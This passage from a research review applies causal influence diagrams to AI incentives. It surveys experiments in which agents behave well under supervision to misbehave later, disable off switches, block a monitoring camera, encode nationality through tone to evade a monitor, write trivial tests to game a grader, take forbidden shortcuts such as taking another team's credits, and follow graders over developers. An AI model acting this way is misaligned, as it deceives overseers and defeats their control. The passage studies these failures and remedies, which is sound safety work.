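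If the designers fitted the recommender's click model to ordinary records of past clicks, its predictions already include the effects of earlier posts on users' opinions. A change in how people react to posts would then change the model, and through it the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this dependence as goal-directed influence on the user. Everitt and colleagues warned against such a model and suggested training one to predict the clicks each post would get if users saw only that post. The same diagram fits both models. A grader trained on an overseer's past judgements raises the same problem if earlier reports swayed those judgements.

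Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no mechanism other than a decision-maker's policy depends on another mechanism. They consider this assumption reasonable in many cases, but an ordinary influence diagram does not show whether it holds.

Their *actor-critic* example, based on an objection by Paul Christiano, has two parts: a critic that predicts the reward for each possible action, and an actor that takes the action with the best prediction. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. If a modeller treats only the critic as an agent, its goal is to predict accurately, and no path from its predictions to that goal passes through the state. The diagram then shows no control incentive on the state, although the whole system acts to influence it. A diagram that treats the two parts as one agent does show the incentive.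 If the state were an overseer's opinion, the first diagram would not show the incentive to influence the overseer.

### The objective that training optimised

Most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, are not agents by this definition, because once training ends they no longer adapt to changes in the effects of their actions. Kenton and colleagues regard the training process as the agent, so the incentives come from the training environment, not the one where the policy is later used.

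In the reporting example, an agent trained with a check that finds half of all faults learns to report honestly. If its operators then freeze its policy and deploy it where the check finds only one fault in ten, it continues to report honestly, even though lying is optimal in a diagram of the new setting. If it had instead trained with the weaker check, it would keep lying under the stronger one, averaging −5 for each fault it concealed when admitting the fault would earn 0. A system that can learn about the new check while it works, as a language model might by reading a description of it, could adapt without retraining.

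*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to build incentives into AI assistants, makes the related point that an incentive that does not enter an agent's decision problem does not affect the agent's behaviour, however people describe it.

Even a correct diagram of the training environment may not describe what the learning algorithm optimises. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose supervisor sometimes replaces the action they choose. They compare four algorithms:

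- *Q-learning* values an action by its reward plus the value of the best action that could follow, even if the supervisor would block that next action.
- *Virtual Sarsa* instead uses the next action that the agent's own policy would choose, again ignoring the supervisor.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that actually occurs. It therefore learns to avoid situations where the supervisor's interventions lower its reward, but it does not take account of interventions in its current action.
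- *Evolution strategies* try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, so they take every intervention into account.

In one experiment, the agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in either place. If the agent enters reality, the supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. The environment also switches the agent's choice of task 10% of the time so that it explores both. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 training runs:

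| Algorithm | Task chosen | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Reward on the chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit (blocked) | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit (blocked) | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit (blocked) | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 3 |

The policy from evolution strategies behaves well in simulation so that the overseer will let it misbehave in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the overseer.

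All four algorithms faced the same supervisor in the same environment, so a diagram of the environment alone could not have predicted these differences. In the diagram for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, the agent's chosen actions always go ahead, so the agent has no incentive to evade the supervisor. The diagram for evolution strategies includes the supervisor's interventions, so the agent can have an incentive to evade them. Langlois and Everitt prove that the table-based version of Q-learning converges to the policy that ignores interventions, provided it keeps trying every action in every situation.

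Ignoring interventions is sometimes undesirable. In a second environment, an agent can disable its off switch before a supervisor interrupts it. In a third, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky but did not disable the switch, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the reverse. Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases if they treat the whisky's effects as part of the environment and the supervisor's interruptions as changes to the agent's actions.

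### When the agent and overseer have different diagrams

In the games in earlier sections, all players know which game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. A MAID is a multi-agent influence diagram, which Koller and Milch introduced. The paper's model includes a diagram of the real situation, the diagrams that each player considers possible, and the players' beliefs about one another's beliefs.

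In their example, a human evaluates an AI system that has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. The AI knows its capabilities and reports them as high or low. It earns 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human is actually testing for honesty and can see the AI's true capabilities. The human earns 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying.

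The AI wrongly believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and sees only the AI's report. It thinks the human gains 1 by deploying a weak system and loses 5 by deploying a strong one. This imagined game has an equilibrium in which the AI always reports low capabilities and the human deploys it only after such a report. The human's average payoff would then be $0.9\cdot 1 - 0.1\cdot 5 = 0.4$, which is better than never deploying.

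In reality, the human catches every strong system that claims to be weak, and the human refuses to deploy it. The AI expects an average of 1 but gets 0.8, and it would have got 1 by telling the truth. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either the real game or the imagined one.

An analyst who drew only the real game would find no deception incentive, because an agent cannot have a signalling incentive about something the overseer always observes. The AI still tries to mislead the human, because its behaviour is optimal for a game other than the real one.

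Game theorists usually handle differing beliefs by assuming that everyone started with the same probabilities and then received different information. That assumption fails here because each player is certain of a game that the other rules out. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that Nash equilibria still exist under standard conditions, but these equilibria constrain the players too little. The human is certain that the game the AI believes it is playing is not real, so nothing the human does in that game can lower the human's expected payoff. An equilibrium may therefore have the human deploying at random in that game, although the AI believes that the human is rational and has no reason to expect random deployment. The human in that game could also deploy only systems that report high capabilities, and the AI would then always claim to be strong.

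Foxabbott and colleagues propose a different solution, which limits how many layers of belief the players have and works upwards from the lowest:

1. Suppose the AI thinks that the human expects honest reports. In the AI's imagined game, the human's best response is to deploy only systems that report low capabilities.
2. The AI's best response is always to report low capabilities.
3. The real human anticipates this, sees the true capabilities and deploys the AI only if its report is honest.

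This gives the expected result, but it depends on the assumption in the first step. If the AI instead thought that the human expected reports to be unrelated to capabilities, it would predict deployment after any report, because deploying would be worth 0.4 on average whatever the report. It would then have no reason to prefer one report to the other. An analyst therefore needs evidence about what an AI system thinks its evaluators expect, which a diagram of the evaluation does not provide. The combined model also has no single graph, so the graphical criteria for incentives do not apply to it as a whole.

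### Repeated decisions and limited memory

An overseer who reads an agent's reports for months may forget most of them. Standard models of repeated decisions under uncertainty usually assume that the decision-maker keeps track of everything relevant in its past observations. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, instead make memory part of the diagram. They draw one period and specify which variables' final values become the starting values for the next. The decision-maker remembers something only if a variable in the diagram carries it forward.

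The examples come from economics. In one, a consumer sees their current funds but not the underlying trend in their income. They may have no memory at all, or a memory that can store only a 0 or a 1. In another version, they choose how accurately to remember, and greater accuracy costs more. Diagrams of oversight could limit the overseer's memory in the same way. For example, an overseer that records only whether an agent has ever made a false report cannot distinguish an agent that made one from an agent that made ten.

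Benthall and Lujan also show how to divide a long problem into parts joined by a *bridge*, the variables that the parts share. Suppose each of two parts has 1,000 possible policies and the bridge has ten possible values. An analyst can solve the later part for each bridge value and then solve the earlier part, comparing about 11,000 cases instead of a million. This works if the decision-maker's observations in the later part include everything about the bridge that matters for later payoffs. Researchers can also test each part separately against data.

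A model divided into periods must carry forward every variable through which the past affects the future. In a simple saving problem, the only such variable is the consumer's savings. If people also get used to what they spent before, the model must carry forward their past spending too. Likewise, an agent's report might affect both the state of a project and how much the overseer trusts the agent. A model that carries only the project's state into the next month omits one way the report can influence the overseer.

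So far the framework covers only one decision-maker. An analyst can study an agent facing an overseer whose memory and responses follow fixed rules, or an overseer facing an agent with a fixed policy, but not two parties who adapt to each other. Benthall and Lujan leave games to future work.

### What designers know about their own systems

Everitt and colleagues accept that their results require the modeller to know the causal relationships, and that causal diagrams are hard to apply to relationships that change over time. They reply that the relationships often follow directly from how the designers built the agent and its objective. Designers choose what an agent observes, how to calculate its reward and which learning algorithm to use. Langlois and Everitt's work supports this reply, because they could predict how each algorithm would treat a supervisor using only its update rule.

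The reply is weaker for edges that pass through people or trained models. A designer knows that an overseer reads the agent's reports, but not how much the reports change what the overseer believes. Designers also can't tell from having built an AI system what kind of test it will think it is taking. Even when someone has the relevant knowledge, the diagram may not include it. In the example of the monthly reports, the company itself retrained the grader, but the person who drew the diagram left out the retraining.

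Modellers can check some of these edges with experiments. Kenton and colleagues point out that their procedure is most practical in software simulations, where it is easy to change a mechanism and retrain the agent. They advise modellers to use only variables that they know how to measure and set. An overseer's decision to approve a report meets this standard, but the overseer's trust in the agent meets it only if the modeller can specify what would count as changing that trust.

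## Experiments with agents trained in small environments

Researchers who build a small simulated environment write its rules themselves, so they know its causal diagram. They can change an agent's objective according to the theory, train the agent, and check whether it behaves as expected from the diagram. Such an experiment can't show whether a diagram drawn for a real overseer is correct.

### Pushing a person aside

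Path-specific objectives ignore an action's effects through a chosen part of the environment. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested them on an agent that has to reach an ice cream. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts before it arrives, and it gets a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person beside a river is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward in itself but clears the short path.

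An agent that maximises the ordinary reward barges and then takes the short path. For the path-specific agent, the designers hold the person's position at its current value when they score an action. Barging doesn't clear the way in this scoring, so the agent takes the long path. This agent earns less reward by design, because the reward leaves out the person's welfare. Farquhar and colleagues also calculated a corrected reward, which subtracts 11 for barging, to measure what the designers wanted.

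| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long path, unless it has barged by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In the last row, an agent that has accidentally pushed the person into the river then takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues think this behavior is often desirable, since the agent adapts to a change it did not seek. It is less reassuring if the delicate state is a monitor. An agent trained this way would have no reason to disable the monitor, but it would take advantage if the monitor broke down.

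A simple penalty for barging would have worked here too, as the paper acknowledges. Penalties work less well when an agent has several ways to get the same result.

### Two ways to avoid a shutdown

Hudson simulated the walk past a shutdown tile, which triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time. An agent could avoid being stopped either by refusing the request or by first pressing the button that disabled the tile. Hudson trained 64 agents under each objective and tested them in two versions of the environment.

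Ordinary agents mostly refused to shut down, accepting in only 6% of runs in one version and 8% in the other. When Hudson removed the option to refuse, agents pushed the button in 62.5% and 79.7% of runs, because refusing was only one of two paths from the agent's choices to its survival. Agents trained on Hudson's transformed goal, which includes a bonus for accepting a shutdown, accepted in 89% and 92% of runs, about as often as they received a request.

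Before the main training, Hudson trained the agents on 512 example runs, some of which used a button. The experiment therefore tests which known route an agent prefers, not whether it would discover the button route on its own.

Rewarding agents for accepting corrections can also lead them to provoke corrections. In Hudson's other environment, agents received a reward of 1 for each fruit they picked, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a request to change their goal. With a large reward for accepting changes, agents accepted 96% of them. They also often passed over ripe fruit next to them to reach supervised fruit and trigger a change.

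Thorstad describes a further approach by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose agents can press a button that makes the game longer. The reward function reduces the reward when an agent repeats a game length, so an agent does best by varying the length at random. The trained agents came close to the optimum in both neutrality about length and task performance. They still lengthened some games, but not because longer games brought a higher reward.

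### A recommender that changes its users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike simulated a recommender whose users change in response to what it shows them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt adapted the simulation and treated the users' preferences as delicate. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The recommender, a small neural network, gets a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the topics they see.

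Farquhar and colleagues ran the experiment for 2,000 steps in 20 environments and repeated it with 100 random seeds. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaced the worst-scoring recommenders with copies of the best. This selection rewards influence over users, because a recommender whose users have become more predictable gets a better score.

To remove that reward, Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used for selection. One version calculated the score as if preferences had never moved from their starting values. A second used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and a third used preferences in which each user's favourite topic gained slightly at every step. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the second slowed it slightly more. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Users' loyalty, which the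 designers had not treated as delicate, changed about as much as before.

Users' preferences kept drifting, however. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender moves preferences faster, even if it gains nothing from doing so, because it shows people the same topics repeatedly. The preferences are therefore not stable. An overseer's attention is also not stable if the overseer checks less carefully after every correct report.

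Krueger and colleagues had proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step so that it does not benefit from the changes it causes. They found that it worked in their simplest tests but not in content recommendation. In the later experiment it slowed the drift at first, but the changing audience eventually made the recommenders more accurate, which increased the drift.

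The designers could check the barging agent's result against a corrected reward. They had no such measure for the recommender because, as Farquhar and colleagues say, they did not know which preferences would be desirable. The recommender experiment shows that users' preferences moved less, but not that users were better off.

### Checking for deception during training

Path-specific training removes any reason an agent has to influence its overseer. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compared it with a method that blocks only deceptive influence. The researchers turned the 2023 definition of deception into a program that checks the definition's three conditions in every possible setting of the game's chance variables. The program assesses the agent's intention by comparison with a reference policy. A policy fails if it meets all three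 conditions in any setting.

*Shielding* applies this test during training. The agent starts with a policy that the designers know to be safe. When training finds a better policy, the program tests it against the current one, and the agent adopts it only if it passes. The newly adopted policy then becomes the reference for the next test.

One of the two test games was the war game, in which a weak signaller can bluff by defending so that the target does not attack. Without a remedy, the signaller learned to bluff. For path-specific training, Sahbane and colleagues cut the edge from the signaller's action to the target's decision. This left only the signaller's own preference for defending when strong and retreating when weak, so it learned to be honest. Shielding produced the same policy.

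In the other game, the signaller sees a number $X$, equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and sends the target a number. The target then bets on $X$. The signaller gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the target bets on the next number up (or on 0 if $X$ is 2). The signaller knows when this is the case, and its best policy is to lie in those cases and tell the truth otherwise. The target does best to believe every message, since nine in ten are true.

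Here the signaller can gain only through the target's bet. Path-specific training cuts that path, which makes every policy equally good, so the agent learned nothing. The agent trained with shielding learned the best honest policy, which is to always report $X$. Path-specific training prevented the deception but left the target worse off than the deception would have. A target whose signaller sends meaningless messages is right only a third of the time, compared with 90% of the time when following the deceptive signaller and always when following an honest one.

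Shielding has drawbacks too. The test covers every possible setting, which is easy for the two settings of the war game or the six of the number game, but a game with 20 yes-or-no chance variables would have over a million. Sahbane and colleagues suggest testing a random sample in larger games, but a sample can miss rare lies. If an agent lies in one in a thousand equally likely settings, a random sample of a thousand will contain no lie about 37% of the time. The target's policy was also fixed throughout. Sahbane and colleagues justify this on the grounds that profitable lies are rare in both games, but a target that was lied to more often would stop trusting the signaller.

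The need for a safe starting policy is a problem because that policy is also the first reference for judging intention. Suppose the signaller in the war game starts with a policy of always retreating, which is safe because it never bluffs. Under the 2023 definition, a bluff does not count as intended to influence the target when the alternative is always to retreat, so the test does not catch it. If the designers start with the honest policy instead, the test catches the bluff, but then they already have the policy they wanted. Sahbane and colleagues say they do not know whether shielding converges to good policies in general.

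### Training one step at a time

An agent can also mislead an overseer by following a plan whose individual steps look harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) on three such plans. MONA trains each action on its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

In the diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state and reward, so the agent has a control incentive on all of them. Under MONA, the action still affects later states, but later rewards don't count towards that action's utility, so the paths through those states don't reach a utility node. Unlike a path-specific objective, MONA doesn't require the designer to decide which later states are delicate.

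A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests it had not written. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote much better code. This result held across ten runs of each method.

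The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it. They think this instruction affected what it explored. MONA also can't stop an agent from cheating in a single step, for example by writing code that lists the expected answer to each test.

**Loan decisions.** The same model summarised a made-up loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most

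$$0.7\cdot 1 + 0.3\cdot(-1) = 0.4.$$

Ordinary training produced agents that scored above this limit and almost never triggered the monitor. They conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these agents' performance fell sharply. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their performance.

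The monitor may not have taught the agents to hide what they were doing. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agents still used tone. The researchers suspect that the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training began.

MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one variant, a frozen copy of a model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the summary's approval equaled the reward for that decision. The agent learned to sway the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

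### Blocking the camera

In *Camera Dropbox*, the agent interferes directly with the overseer's view. It moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes, and it receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can push a box into the camera's line of sight and then get both boxes into the hole undetected.

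Farquhar, Varma and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the training looked, from 1 to 50. When training looked one step ahead, the agent did not learn to block the camera, and longer horizons made blocking more common. They also started one set of agents with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained the behaviour away. This is good evidence that the changed incentive matters, because these agents already knew how to block the camera and can't have stopped merely because they hadn't discovered it.

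The approval in these tests came from a policy that already did the task as intended, so the simulated overseer knew how useful each action was. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, agents could do the task well at some horizon without blocking the camera. Finding that horizon outside a simulation would be harder, because how long a horizon is safe depends on how complicated the cheating is. In a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe.

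*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took exact figures from the original team's released data, then replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating, and the agent received the difference between the two estimates as approval.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
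|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat at it. The learned-approval runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most used a single random seed. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

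Even with ideal approval, an agent might still carry out a longer plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues note that it might complete the set-up for cheating by accident, or because the set-up brings short-term reward, and then be close enough to the reward for cheating to exploit it. The barging agent that takes the short path after an accidental push behaves similarly.

### Two agents learning at once

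The MONA team built another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a private limit for each auction and earned the difference between its limit and the price if it won. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to keep them competing. The agents tried to collude during training, and some signalled a high limit by opening with a bid of 0.0001 and a low one by opening with 0.01. But under both methods they settled on bidding up to their limits, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents over long episodes.

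This was the only MONA environment in which another party learned along with the agent. The target in the deception games kept a fixed policy, the recommender's users changed by a fixed rule, and the loan monitor was a frozen model. These experiments therefore bear on the theory of one agent facing an overseer with fixed behaviour. They do not test what happens when an overseer notices that agents have changed and revises its policy in response.

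## Experiments with language-model agents

The MONA team chose the rewards used to train its language model, so the team knew what belonged in the diagram's utility node. Researchers who test a finished commercial model can design a task and its consequences, but they don't know exactly what training made the model pursue. If the model doesn't behave as a diagram predicts, the diagram may have the wrong paths, or the model may have a different objective or have failed to work out its best option.

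Researchers can still change what an action leads to and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which is how Kenton and colleagues identify agents.

### Shortcuts that help the task and shortcuts that do not

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven computer tasks of the kind a remote office worker might do. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is running out of credits for its cloud service. The agent can scale the services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent can disable shutdown controls to save a training run. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, and a program checked the final state of the system to see whether the agent had used it.

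In the diagram of these tasks, the agent's action can affect completion along two paths, one through the official procedure and the other through the shortcut. Company policy has an information link to the agent's decision. The researchers ran eight versions of each task three times with each model, which makes 210 runs per version:

| Version | Shortcut | Runs in which agents took it |
|---|---|---:|
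| Baseline | Forbidden | 4 |
| Agent is watched | Forbidden | 6 |
| Policy is vague | Unclear | 14 |
| Stakes are critical | Forbidden | 4 |
| Stakes are critical and existential | Forbidden | 3 |
| Shortcut helps the task | Permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut doesn't help the task | Permitted | 1 |
| Official procedure is blocked | Forbidden | 37 |

The paper gives the first and last counts directly. The others follow from its percentage differences and its total of 86 shortcuts in 1,680 runs.

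The two versions that permit the shortcut test the path from the shortcut to completion. Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, which supports the prediction that they take it for what it achieves. The numbers are small partly because agents rarely needed the shortcut. When the official procedure was open, they used it to complete 96% of tasks.

Blocking the official procedure left the shortcut as the only way to complete the task, and the number of runs in which agents used it rose from 4 to 37. Agents still didn't take it in the other 173 runs. An agent that cared only about completing the task, and could find the shortcut, would have taken it every time. When the cloud team could get no more credits officially, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. A diagram that fits both models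 needs a second edge into the utility node, for breaking policy, with a weight that differs from model to model. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none.

In a follow-up with the Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers gave them an approved way to report that they were stuck, and also to 4 of 18 when the researchers only reminded them of the policy. The reporting option changes the graph by adding an acceptable way to finish. The reminder doesn't add one, so it must have changed how much weight the models gave to a rule, or whether they noticed it.

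### Incentives built into a task and incentives stated in a prompt

If wording can change behaviour as much as a new option does, a reward described in a prompt may not give a model any incentive at all. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in six environments, with 13,590 scenarios in total. They varied the size of the incentive, the difficulty of succeeding without manipulation, and the instructions, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it.

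In their bargaining game, two players divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them. A player whose true valuation is 10 gets about 9 tokens if it is honest and the other player claims 100, but gets 50 if it also claims 100. The researchers set a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for misstating a valuation. A penalty of 250 outweighs any gain from lying, because a player can win at most 100 tokens. In the diagram, one path leads from the claim through the division of tokens to the player's utility. The experiment tests the direct edge that the penalty adds from a false claim to that utility.

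Five of the six models almost stopped lying at the highest penalty. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, lied about as often as before, although honesty was always the better choice. It was also the only model that does not reason at length before answering. Theorems about optimal policies therefore need not describe how a particular model behaves.

Zaman and colleagues measured how steeply manipulation changed as the incentive grew. The average slope was 0.250 in bargaining and 0.181 in a committee where the agent secretly favoured one candidate. In both environments, the incentive was part of the game's rules. In the other four, the incentive restated an objective the agent already had or multiplied that objective's value, and the slopes ranged from 0.010 to 0.079. They conclude that merely stating an incentive in a prompt does not change behaviour.

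A diagram would predict part of this result. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by the same number doesn't change which policy is best, though adding a penalty for false claims does. If every payoff in the reporting example were ten times larger, lying would still be the better policy only when the check finds fewer than a third of faults. A multiplier could matter to a model with a fixed reluctance to lie, because the gain from lying would grow while the reluctance stayed the same. Even so, a weak response to a multiplier is poor evidence that models ignore stated incentives.

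Nobody trained the models on these payoffs, so the built-in incentives also reached them as descriptions of the rules. The two groups may therefore differ in whether the description connects a particular act to a particular consequence. The comparison also spans different tasks, and Zaman and colleagues warn against comparing the size of slopes across tasks. A cleaner test would announce the same penalty in two versions of a repeated bargaining game but deduct it in only one. Any difference after the first round would then come from the deduction, not the wording.

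Models also differed in ways the averages don't show. In one environment, an agent sorts a user's email after receiving a hidden instruction that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, will count against its performance. The average slope was 0.079, but it was 0.203 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.187 for Grok 4, so at least two models responded to a stated incentive. The slope was no more than 0.042 for the other four.

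The email task also resembles a case in which an agent controls what its overseer knows. The agent's sorting affects both its performance score and what the user sees, but the user's knowledge does not affect the score. An agent that hides the complaints leaves the user uninformed as a side effect, as in SmartVault. Llama hid messages on the topic about 20 percentage points more often than it misrouted others, even when instructed never to let the topic affect its decisions. Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost none under any instruction.

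A model's behaviour in one of these environments is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. Across the first five environments, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.055, which is close to zero.

### Following the grader or the developer

The experiments so far test whether a model responds to a consequence, while *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whose approval it responds to. In training, a model's action affects both the score an automatic grader gives it and whether its developers get what they wanted. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the score behaves the same as one that pursues the developers' intentions. Researchers have to make the score and the intentions conflict to learn which belongs in the utility node.

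The researchers changed what the model believed by training one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the developers prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. If the copies then differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the model is following the grader rather than the developers.

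The researchers could have stated the preferences in a prompt, but a capable model might not believe the prompt or might suspect a test. In one transcript, a model that read about conflicting preferences sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can complete the task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

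| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version became more honest under both sets of documents, perhaps because both drew attention to promises.

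The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests in which the conflict was over harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, models sided more with the grader against users, developers and an invented European law. Results changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents. The method also correctly identified whom three specially trained models had learned to please. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

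By the definitions, the late model's decision responds to the grader's preferences. The experiment tests the path from the action to the score and the information link that carries the grader's preferences to the decision. It does not test whether the model would mislead a grader that could see less of its work, because the experiment never varied what the grader could see.

The trend also may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after similar training, but did not find the effect.

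### Why varied training may favour the grader

A diagram of the training environment cannot explain the change in o3. If the grader always rewards what the developers want in that environment, then satisfying the grader, doing what the developers want, and following a habit that happens to work are all optimal policies. The diagram does not distinguish between them, and which one the model learns depends on the training process.

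Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a model trains for 100,000 episodes split evenly among ten environments, a habit that works in only one of them gets 10,000 episodes of practice. With a thousand environments, it gets 100. Working out what the grader rewards can be useful in all 100,000 episodes in both cases.

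*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a small mathematical model of training, reaches a similar conclusion. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed. This is a hypothesis about real training, which designers could test by varying the number of environments while holding the total amount of training constant.

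A trait can also spread when nothing rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. For example, suppose a grader rewards only thorough reports, half of all reports are thorough, and 80% of the thorough ones flatter the reader, compared with 20% of the rest, so that half of all reports contain flattery. If training raises the share of thorough reports to 90% and the proportions within each group stay the same, 74% of all reports will contain flattery.

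The diagram for that example has no path from flattery to the reward, so it correctly rules out a control incentive on the reader's opinion, but the reader still gets more flattery. So when a behaviour that influences people becomes more common during training, an overseer cannot conclude that training rewarded the influence.

### Giving an agent a diagram of its own task

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that draws a causal influence diagram of its task, reads a text version of the diagram before each action, and revises it when it learns something new. The diagram's utility nodes represent helpfulness and safety.

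In one test, a user asked an agent to share their most recent message, which contained a verification code. An agent whose diagram included a utility node for privacy violations asked for consent first. An agent with an ordinary safety prompt said that it should not share sensitive information, then shared the message.

The researchers tested four models on three sets of tasks. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the rates at which agents refused risky requests were:

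| Tasks | Existing safety prompt | Diagram, revised during the task | Diagram, never revised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Controlling a phone | About 26% | 80% | 37% |
| Running code | 31% | 47% | 46% |
| Explicitly harmful requests | About 74% | 87% | 85% |

Revising the diagram mattered most in phone tasks, where risks often appeared only after the agent had started. For example, a user might ask the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the friend's messages might describe a theft. Using the diagram roughly tripled the cost of each action. Some agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, mainly because they asked permission to read text messages.

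These results do not show that the causal structure was responsible. To draw the diagram, the agent had to list safety outcomes as utility nodes, and a plain list of the same outcomes might have worked as well. Comparing a correct diagram with one that has the same nodes but scrambled edges would settle this. The study also does not test whether diagrams predict a model's incentives, because here the diagram is something the model observes. The diagram's quality also depends on the model. Text planted by an attacker led Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B to add incorrect nodes.

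### Varying only what the overseer knows

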